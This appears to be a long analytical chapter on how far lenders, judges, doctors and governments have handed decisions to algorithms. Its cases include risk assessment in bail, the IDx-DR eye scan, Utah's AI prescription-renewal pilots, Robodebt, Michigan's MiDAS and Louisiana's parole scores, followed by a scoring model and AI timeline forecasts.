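Judges might also be more lenient when they can place some of the blame on a score. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders provided only for longer sentences, yet sentences fell after the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac speculate that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

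New Jersey shows that judges don't always return to their old habits. Its jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Governors who supported the reform appoint the judges there, whereas Kentucky's judges are elected. The reform made many other changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the decline the tool caused.

### The dispute over race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, of bias against Black defendants. Other researchers analysed similar data and found no bias. Both could be right, because they measured bias differently. The example below uses 1,000 invented defendants from each of two groups.

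| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High risk and arrested again | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Low risk and arrested again | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Not arrested again | 600 | 720 |
| Not arrested again but rated high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

A high rating means the same 60% risk of a new arrest in both groups, which is how the defenders tested fairness. But among people who are not arrested again, those in Group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to get a high rating, and ProPublica objected to this kind of gap. When one group has a higher rate of new arrests, no realistic tool can satisfy both tests.

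Critics also doubt the arrest data. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have longer records and more new arrests for the same behaviour, so the tool can look accurate while repeating the bias. This is the wrong-label problem again, and it is harder to fix here than in the health-cost example because courts have no independent record of who committed crimes. In 2019, 27 scholars said that such technical problems could not be solved and recommended other reforms.

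*Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a rebuttal by scholars in Law360, argues that carefully analysed data are far better than a judge's gut feeling, and that designers can reduce the bias in the data. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that her court used to consider jobs and community ties, which counted against homeless people, and that the PSA had ended this.

Virginia's results partly support each side. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the sentencing tool widened racial gaps statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Gaps did widen in the courts that relied on the tool most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to excuse a high score when the defendant was white. Removing the judges would have ended that favouritism but not the difference in scores.

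### Loomis and the California vote

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years mentioned his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a formula that its owner kept secret, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the formula is secret and that there are doubts about how the tool classifies minority offenders. In the SCHUFA case, the court treated a score as the decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. Wisconsin's court allowed scores only if sentencing judges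 don't rely on them that heavily, which keeps sentencing at level 1.

California's governor signed a law in August 2018 to replace money bail with a system based partly on risk assessment. The bail industry, whose business the law would have ended, forced a referendum, and about 56% of voters rejected the law in November 2020. Some civil rights campaigners also opposed it because they feared biased tools and wide powers to detain. The result is therefore a poor measure of voters' views on algorithms. But the law lost even though it left judges considerable discretion, so a proposal to remove the judge would probably do worse.

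Courts can also rule against how judges use their discretion. In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed with a trial court that bail practices in Harris County, Texas, were unconstitutional because decisions were arbitrary. The trial court had found that county judges did not follow staff recommendations to release people up to 66% of the time.

### Adoption without handover

Outcomes were known soon enough and were measurable enough to build these tools. Most bail outcomes arrive within months or a couple of years, and courts had old records to learn from, as Fair Isaac did. Sentencing is a much weaker candidate for AI than bail because reducing risk is only one of its aims, and the Virginia judges plainly cared about others.

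Judges faced no competition that would push them to hand over the decision. Kentucky and Virginia turned to risk assessment because prisons were straining their budgets, but the judges who decided each case didn't pay for the cells. A lender loses money on defaults and misses out on profit when it wrongly refuses a loan, while an elected judge is hurt mainly by releasing the wrong person.

Judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, but they faced public blame, which worked much like a malpractice penalty that applied only to releases. Legitimacy was the strongest barrier, since the Wisconsin court and California's voters both resisted measures that fell far short of full automation. The PSA's framework could once recommend detention, but the newer version only suggests conditions of release.

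The most important difference from mortgages is the penalty for an override. A lender that approved a borrower against Fannie Mae's rules couldn't sell Fannie Mae the loan, but a Kentucky judge who rejected the default lost nothing, and the legislature that had adopted the tool wasn't in the courtroom to enforce it. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk assessment can bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from it.

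Kentucky's early release for lesser charges comes closest to handing over the decision in these states. It works because no judge has to agree and because it can only let people out. Louisiana's parole law is a rare case in which a score can instead rule out parole.

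## Clinical decision support: from advice to autonomous decisions

Doctors, like judges, have had advisory software for decades and have been free to ignore it. Clinical decision support is software that helps with diagnosis or treatment decisions, or makes them itself. It dates back to about 1970, and some of the earliest systems did better than experienced doctors in tests.

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor answered questions about a patient, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules that the team had worked out with specialists. In one test, eight specialists rated treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty members in the test. No hospital adopted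 MYCIN. Medical records were on paper, so a busy doctor would have had to type the whole case into a terminal.

In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal wrote a program to diagnose patients with sudden abdominal pain. It calculated the most likely cause from how common each cause was and how often it had produced each symptom in earlier patients. The program diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients correctly, compared with 79.6% for the senior doctor on each case. It did worse on patients in Copenhagen. Eight British hospitals later tried it on more than 16,000 people, and the doctors' own first diagnoses improved from 46% correct to 65%. Much of that gain seems to have come from the standard form on which doctors had to record symptoms and from regular feedback on their results, both of which a hospital could adopt without leaving any decision to a program.

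### Advice that a doctor still has to check

In 1998 the FDA approved the first software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about each one. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid extra for each use, and within about ten years radiologists were using the software on roughly three quarters of Medicare patients' mammograms. Early studies suggested it could raise detection by up to 20%. In 2015 Constance Lehman and her colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

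The marks may have helped so little because useful ones were so rare. Of 1,000 women screened, about five have cancer. Suppose a radiologist finds four of the five unaided and the software marks the fifth, but it also puts two false marks on each woman's images, about as many as the early products did. The one useful mark is then among 2,000 false ones, and a radiologist who has dismissed several hundred marks in a row may well dismiss that one too.

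The software saved no labour because someone still had to read every image, so it was worth paying for only if it made radiologists better at reading them.

### An eye scan with no second reader

IDx-DR, the eye scanner that the FDA authorised in 2018, needs no second reading by a clinician. A clinic employee with a few hours' training photographs both eyes. The software rejects unusable pictures, then looks for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild.

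Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the software on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. A specialist centre in Wisconsin read more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. The software detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). Both figures beat the thresholds the company had agreed with the FDA beforehand, 85% and 82.5%. The software gave no usable result for about 4% of people. The company paid for the trial, but the preset thresholds and the outside reading centre left it little room to make the product look better than it was.

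About 24% of the people in the trial had the disease. Among 1,000 patients like them, the software would correctly refer 209 people and needlessly refer 71. It would send the other 720 home for a year, including 31 (about 4%) whose retinopathy it had missed. A perfect eye specialist would do better, but for many of these patients the alternative was no examination, because roughly half of Americans with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination.

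The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnosis when clinics use the product as intended. The American Medical Association has recommended since 2019 that makers of autonomous AI do this. A primary care doctor who can't read a retinal image therefore doesn't have to take responsibility for the software's reading, although she must still follow up on a referral.

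Medical AI had no billing code for a diagnosis made without a doctor until 2021, when Medicare set a national rate of $45.36 for the eye scan. The rate includes nothing for a physician's work, but it allows more than twice as much for equipment and running costs as the equivalent code for a human reading. Even so, some researchers have argued that clinics may lose money on each patient they scan.

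Few clinics used it at first. In a database holding roughly 40% of American insurance claims, clinics had billed for the scan 15,097 times by June 2023, two and a half years after the code took effect. Sixteen kinds of medical AI had billing codes by then, and twelve had 1,000 claims or fewer. The only other one with more than 10,000 claims, at 67,306, was software that models blood flow through the heart's arteries and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Neighbourhoods where clinics used medical AI were about twice as likely to be high-income as those in a random sample of other claims, even though the technology is meant to reach people without specialists.

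The eye scan figure scales up to perhaps 40,000 nationwide, or about one for every thousand Americans with diabetes. That number would have to grow several hundredfold before software made most of these decisions. Use was growing exponentially, so it is surely much higher now. IDx-DR works at level 3 or 4 wherever a clinic has it, but US eye screening as a whole was far from a handover in 2023.

### Utah's prescription renewals

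Utah has let two companies begin using AI with patients while they collect evidence, whereas the FDA required a trial before clinics could rely on IDx-DR. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes this as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

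Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy; otherwise, the case goes to a doctor.

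The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. In practice this is close to an approve-only rule, because the software either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a human.

Human review loosens in three stages. Nolla Health, whose AI has prescribed acne treatments in Utah since October 2026, follows the same three stages with smaller numbers.

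| | A doctor approves each one first | A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla | First 100 prescriptions | Up to the 500th | After that |

On the forecast's scale, the first stage is level 1. The second is level 3, because the patient can collect the drug before anyone has reviewed the decision. When Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required", it was describing the plan. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that human doctors were still reviewing every order in July. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) also reported that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

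### Five months of results

In May, the state published figures for the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Some accounts give 97% instead. Fierce Healthcare explains that a second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and that in 97% of cases at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate.

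The software would therefore renew 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would approve 655 of those renewals and the second about 43 more, leaving about 22 that neither would approve as they stood. The doctors also thought that 31% of the cases the software had passed to them, or about 87 of the 1,000 requests, didn't need a doctor. So far the software errs more often by passing on cases unnecessarily than by renewing requests it shouldn't.

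The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since started an independent review. Agreement with experts is also the weaker kind of label, and the second opinions show that doctors don't always agree with each other.

Harm would be a better measure, but the pilot is too small to detect much of it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the system's disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

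If all 1,250 patients in the first two stages come through without a serious injury, the highest plausible injury rate is still 0.24%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of patients. With 100,000 patients a year, that rate would mean 240 serious injuries annually. Sampling would also be slow to detect a rise in errors. Noticing an increase from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 reviewed cases, which at a 10% sample means waiting for 38,000 renewals.

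### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. In its letter, the board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because somebody has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. It said patients who skip this review can stay on outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that the drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

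The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal in the first stage, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't address the third stage, which the board was worried about.

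The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a better reply two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics had complained that the software can check which drugs a patient has collected but not the full medical record, including laboratory results and hospital notes. The memo argues that many human renewals are no better informed. Covering doctors approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

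This is the right comparison, since the alternative to the software is ordinary practice, not an ideal doctor. But the memo also concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's entire focus. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider to keep them.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't against AI prescribing but told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic instead had a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its first diagnosis matched the clinician's in about 80% of cases. Bressman has a point, because diagnosing a sore throat and renewing a heart drug are different tasks.

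A representative of the national federation of state medical boards said at a June meeting that the federation has written guidance only for AI that assists a doctor, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). One board member at the meeting complained that the state had started by asking how to do this rather than whether to do it.

Supporters of the pilot suspect that doctors are protecting their incomes. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model bill would license AI medical services, told Perrone that economic interests lay behind much of the pushback. That may be partly true, but doctors who only wanted to keep the business would probably not have singled out so few drugs, and the state acted on their specific worries. The May memo proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which has since come off the list. For blood thinners,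 it proposed screening questions before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a doctor, and a compulsory visit to a physician after about 90 days. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told the programme that courts haven't yet decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

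The contract leaves patients free to sue. It also protects the licence of the doctor whose name appears on the prescription. Utah won't discipline her for relying on the software as long as she only signs off in name and has no contact with the patient, though patients may still be able to sue her.

Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy first objected to these terms four months after the launch, and may not have known about them earlier. It proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. By October it had adopted stricter terms in its contract with Nolla. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm from its AI's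 output and requires the company to submit its terms for review before starting.

### From renewing to prescribing

Nolla's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it issues the first prescription, so it has to diagnose the patient. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Patients with mild to moderate acne can get a cream or other topical treatment, and severe or complicated cases go to a doctor. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

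Prescribing acne cream isn't a high-stakes decision by the forecast's definition, since a bad choice rarely does lasting harm and the patient can stop using it. Nolla matters more as a precedent. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands a tool after it has been accepted, without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe.

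### Winning on simulated cases

The most capable diagnostic software is much further from making autonomous decisions. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that isn't limited to one disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

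These margins are enormous, much larger than de Dombal's, and should be taken seriously. But they don't amount to a handover, because no patient's care depended on the answers, so a needless biopsy couldn't injure anyone. The published cases also have known answers, whereas many real patients recover before anyone identifies their illness, and a doctor has to decide when to stop testing them. And someone had already examined each patient and recorded the findings, so the software didn't have to do that part of the work.

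A regulator would also struggle to test such a system the way the FDA tested IDx-DR. That trial needed about 200 people with retinopathy to measure sensitivity, and researchers found them among some 800 patients because the disease is common in people with diabetes. For an illness that affects one patient in 1,000, finding 200 cases would take about 200,000 patients, and a general diagnostician has to recognise hundreds of illnesses like that. Researchers could use old records, which is far cheaper, or measure accuracy across all illnesses together, but a system with a good average could still regularly miss a rare, deadly disease.

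### Why narrow, repeatable tasks moved first

A narrow task makes liability manageable. An insurer can put a price on 31 missed cases in 1,000 when every miss is of the same kind and the maker has measured the rate. It has much less information for pricing software that might make any mistake in medicine. The mock-juror experiments don't show how harshly a court would treat software that worked alone. Digital Diagnostics could take that risk for one disease, but a company that took it for every disease would face unpredictable verdicts over many kinds of error.

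Repetition also helps with measurement. The question is the same from one eye scan to the next and nearly the same across most renewals, so a few hundred reviewed cases are a useful guide to the next few hundred. The eye scan results could be checked against the Wisconsin readings, a good external standard. Renewals can be checked only by whether doctors agree, yet Utah went ahead, which suggests that a weak standard is no great obstacle when most of the decisions are routine.

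Feedback speed explains little here. A missed case of retinopathy may not be discovered until the next year's scan, and a bad renewal may never be traced to the decision that caused it. Having doctors review early cases provides quicker feedback, but it shows only what doctors think.

Both tasks fill a gap where patients often go without a doctor. Primary care clinics rarely have an eye specialist, and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes Doctronic's claim that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. As in the courts, the pressure to hand these tasks to AI came from a backlog, and rivalry between hospitals added little. The large difference is that a company can charge for clearing a medical backlog but cannot open a rival court.

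Doctors, more than patients, have questioned the legitimacy of these services. Patients choose to use them, can ask for a human, and get what they came for when they receive a renewal. Licensing laws, which only a state can waive, also give the doctors' resistance legal force. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing it, according to Perrone. The FDA has not authorised any medical chatbot but seems content to leave them alone for now.

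Most prescription renewals, such as those for acne cream, carry little risk, which is much of the reason Utah was willing to try automating them. For drugs such as blood thinners, where a wrong renewal can kill, the state has proposed sending patients back to a doctor.

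## What the three histories show, and cases that test them

Decades ago, lenders, doctors and judges all had formulas that rivalled their judgment, but lenders have handed over the most decisions, doctors a few and judges almost none. The table shows how the three fields score on the five factors, from 0 if a factor blocks a handover to 1 if it favours one. A high score for liability means that liability does little to prevent a handover.

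| | Credit, 1995 | Bail, 2015 | Diagnosis, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback speed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Measurability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Competitive pressure | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Liability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Legitimacy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Plain average** | **0.80** | **0.38** | **0.46** |
| **Mean of drivers × lower gate** | **0.64** | **0.08** | **0.15** |

These scores are judgments made after the outcomes were known, and hindsight surely affected them. Bail gets only 0.2 for legitimacy partly because of the *Loomis* ruling in 2016 and the California vote in 2020. Someone scoring it in 2015, when state after state was adopting risk assessment, might well have given it 0.5.

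### Adding the factors up, or letting one of them block

The plain average weights the five factors equally, so strong competition can make up for poor legitimacy. The second rule averages the three drivers (feedback speed, measurability and competition) and multiplies the result by the lower of the two gate scores (liability and legitimacy). For bail, the drivers average 0.4 and the lower gate score is 0.2, which gives 0.08.

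The second rule assumes that drivers can substitute for one another but gates can't. Lenders accepted slow feedback because they had good records and their rivals were automating. But if a hospital can't insure its software, patients' approval of the software doesn't make up for that.

Both rules put credit first, diagnosis second and bail last, so these three cases can't show which rule is better. Almost any rule would put credit first, because credit scores at least as high as the other two on every factor. Random numbers would produce the right order one time in six. The second rule is also sensitive to hindsight in the scores. If bail scored 0.5 for legitimacy, its total under that rule would be 0.20 and it would move ahead of diagnosis, whereas the plain average would still put bail last.

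The two rules' scores differ most for a field with strong drivers and a very low score on one gate. If legitimacy scores 0.1 and the other four factors score 0.9, the plain average is 0.74, not far below credit's score. The second rule gives 0.09, about the same as bail's. A fairer test of either rule would use cases that played no part in choosing the factors.

### Robodebt

Four public bodies gave software a large part in harsh decisions despite weak measurement. None of them faced a physical deadline like those that defibrillators and collision avoidance systems must meet.

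Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job, went on benefits and truthfully reported no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

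She then had to prove that she didn't owe the money. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so the payslips she needed could be years old. If she couldn't produce them, the averaged figure stood. The agency had handed over, at roughly level 3, the decision about whether someone owed a debt and how much.

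The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

The Australian government received plenty of feedback on Robodebt. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The government still continued the scheme for another three years, whereas California took six days to act on Waymo's near misses. Quick feedback therefore seems to help only when somebody has to respond to it.

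The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government later cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that included A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total debts the scheme raised.

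### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed fraud to get benefits. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions and that the agency had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). This was level 4, and it covered claims going back to 2007.

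Michigan has admitted that 93% of the fraud findings no human reviewed were wrong, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports. A fuller review reversed 85% of 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

Appeals could have exposed the errors much sooner. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. But the agency notified people so badly that those it accused could miss the deadline to appeal, so it didn't see the evidence that its system was failing.

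The agency had little financial reason to look for that evidence. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024), and legislators used the fines to help balance the state budget, according to a news report quoted by Boing Boing (2016). Unlike a lender, which loses money when its model approves the wrong person, Michigan collected money from MiDAS's false accusations, at least until the courts intervened.

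Staff began reviewing fraud findings in 2015, shortly before a critical audit, but compensation took far longer. Claimants sued that year, and the state maintained that it owed them no damages, a position its Supreme Court rejected in 2022. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people had faced computer-generated fraud accusations, but only about 8,100 were eligible for payment, which works out at roughly $2,500 each before legal fees.

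### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch case is less clear, because the tax office's risk model mainly flagged parents who might be cheating on childcare benefit, and officials then acted against them. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) reports that officials immediately stopped payments to parents they accused, demanded past benefits back in one sum and left almost no way to appeal. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

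This was officially level 1, but the flag may have decided much of the outcome, because the tax office admits in Toeslagen's *Compensation scheme* that it assumed from the start that these parents probably weren't entitled to the benefit. Harsh laws and compliant courts also contributed to the scandal, and BTW Media cautions against looking for "a single technical culprit". The scandal is therefore weaker evidence about handovers than Robodebt or MiDAS.

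The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021. Three years later, 68,376 people had come forward, and the finance ministry had recognised 33,335 of them as victims entitled to €30,000 each (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The number of real victims is now in dispute. Once the parents had public sympathy, the errors went in their favour. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation that found the ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents without good reason, despite warnings from officials.

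### Parole in Louisiana

Louisiana's law is still in force. Since August 2024, prisoners there have needed a low-risk score to get parole. The score is one of five conditions in the Louisiana Legislature's digest of the act. It comes from TIGER, a tool that the state built with university researchers to work out which classes or counselling a prisoner needed. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high score, though some couldn't have applied for parole anyway. ProPublica found that most of the factors TIGER uses, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, are fixed by the prisoner's past.

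This is the reverse of an approve-only rule, because the score alone can block parole, at level 4, but a prisoner who passes still needs the unanimous vote of a human panel. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had a hearing scheduled when the state wrote to say that his moderate score made him ineligible. In 2021 the board had questioned another man's moderate score, heard from his warden and released him. He has since complied with his parole terms, but one success doesn't show that such scores are usually wrong.

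Nobody has published an error rate for the refusals, and the selective labels problem would make one hard to calculate.

The law's effect on releases is also hard to isolate. The board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to ProPublica. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, it would have released about 343 people, so the further drop to 185 came from granting parole less often. The score can't easily explain the lower grant rate, since it should have left the board with safer candidates. The unanimity rule and Landry's appointment of five of the seven members are more likely causes. The fall in hearings also has several causes, including a new requirement of three years without a serious disciplinary offence.

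The official reason for the law was efficiency. Its sponsor said hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones, but the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

The score will decide fewer cases over time, because the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) abolishes parole for most crimes committed from August 2024 onwards. The costs could last longer. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the state's rollback of parole will double its prison population by 2034.

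### Power to object

The five factors predict these cases poorly. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 had scored the recovery of benefit debts at 0.4 on each driver, 0.6 for liability and 0.2 for legitimacy. The plain average would have been 0.40 and the second rule would have given 0.08, so under either rule debt recovery would have seemed about as unlikely to be automated as bail. But Australia automated it that year, using simple arithmetic.

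The factors don't include how little power the affected people had to object. Benefit claimants can't switch to another provider, and suing over a few thousand dollars rarely makes sense for one person. Louisiana's prisoners can't vote. In a statement, the Prime Minister of Australia accused the previous government's ministers of ignoring victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. The accusation comes from their political opponents, but the tribunal rulings are consistent with it.

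Disapproval blocks a handover only if somebody can turn it into a lost customer, a lost vote or a court order. One way to include this is to let *L* be the legitimacy score and *p* the power of the people who object, from 0 to 1. The gate then becomes

1 − *p*(1 − *L*)

With full power, the legitimacy gate equals *L*, as before. With no power, it equals 1, which means it is fully open however much people hate the system. If *p* is 0.2 for benefit debts, the legitimacy gate rises from 0.2 to 0.84. Liability, at 0.6, is then the lower gate, and the second rule gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which puts benefit debts ahead of diagnosis. The results for credit and diagnosis don't change with *p*, because liability already limits them at least as much as legitimacy does.

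Bail is a harder test, since most defendants in jail are poor and have little influence. If *p* were also 0.2 for bail, it would score 0.20 and wrongly rank above diagnosis. It ranks below diagnosis only if *p* is above about 0.78. That is plausible if *p* covers everyone with a reason to object, including judges who would lose the decision, defence lawyers, civil rights campaigners and the bail industry that forced California's referendum. Doctors in Utah similarly objected on patients' behalf. Louisiana's parole board also stood to lose its authority, and a former member asked, "Why have a parole board?" But the legislature could overrule the board.

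This correction fits the cases partly because it was based on them. In each case, the handover also happened and went badly enough to make news. Officials may have dropped other harsh schemes because a minister was uneasy, even though the people affected were powerless to complain, and those schemes would leave little trace. The correction will deserve more confidence if it predicts something new.

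When the people affected have little power, the legitimacy gate also seems to come later, but it isn't permanently removed. A court eventually helped Robodebt's victims, and a new government held the royal commission it had promised during its election campaign. In Michigan, victims got help through an audit and a lawsuit. A handover that affects people with little power can therefore happen early and still be fragile, while a lender's customers keep using a system they find convenient.

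It also matters whether the software grants something or takes it away. Software approved loans and, in Utah's plan, renews prescriptions, while in Australia, Michigan and Louisiana it took something away from people. The pattern isn't strict, since lenders' software also refuses applicants. But a rule that lets software approve and not refuse looks much more likely where the people affected, or professionals who would speak for them, can resist effectively.

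### Could rising capability override all five?

Some forecasters expect AI to improve so much that these factors may hardly matter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a leading company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

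Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The result is good reason to expect faster progress, but it also shows how wrong their models can be.

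The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its experts' forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, compared with 35–65% by the end of 2027 for the AI Futures Project's even more demanding standard of skill.

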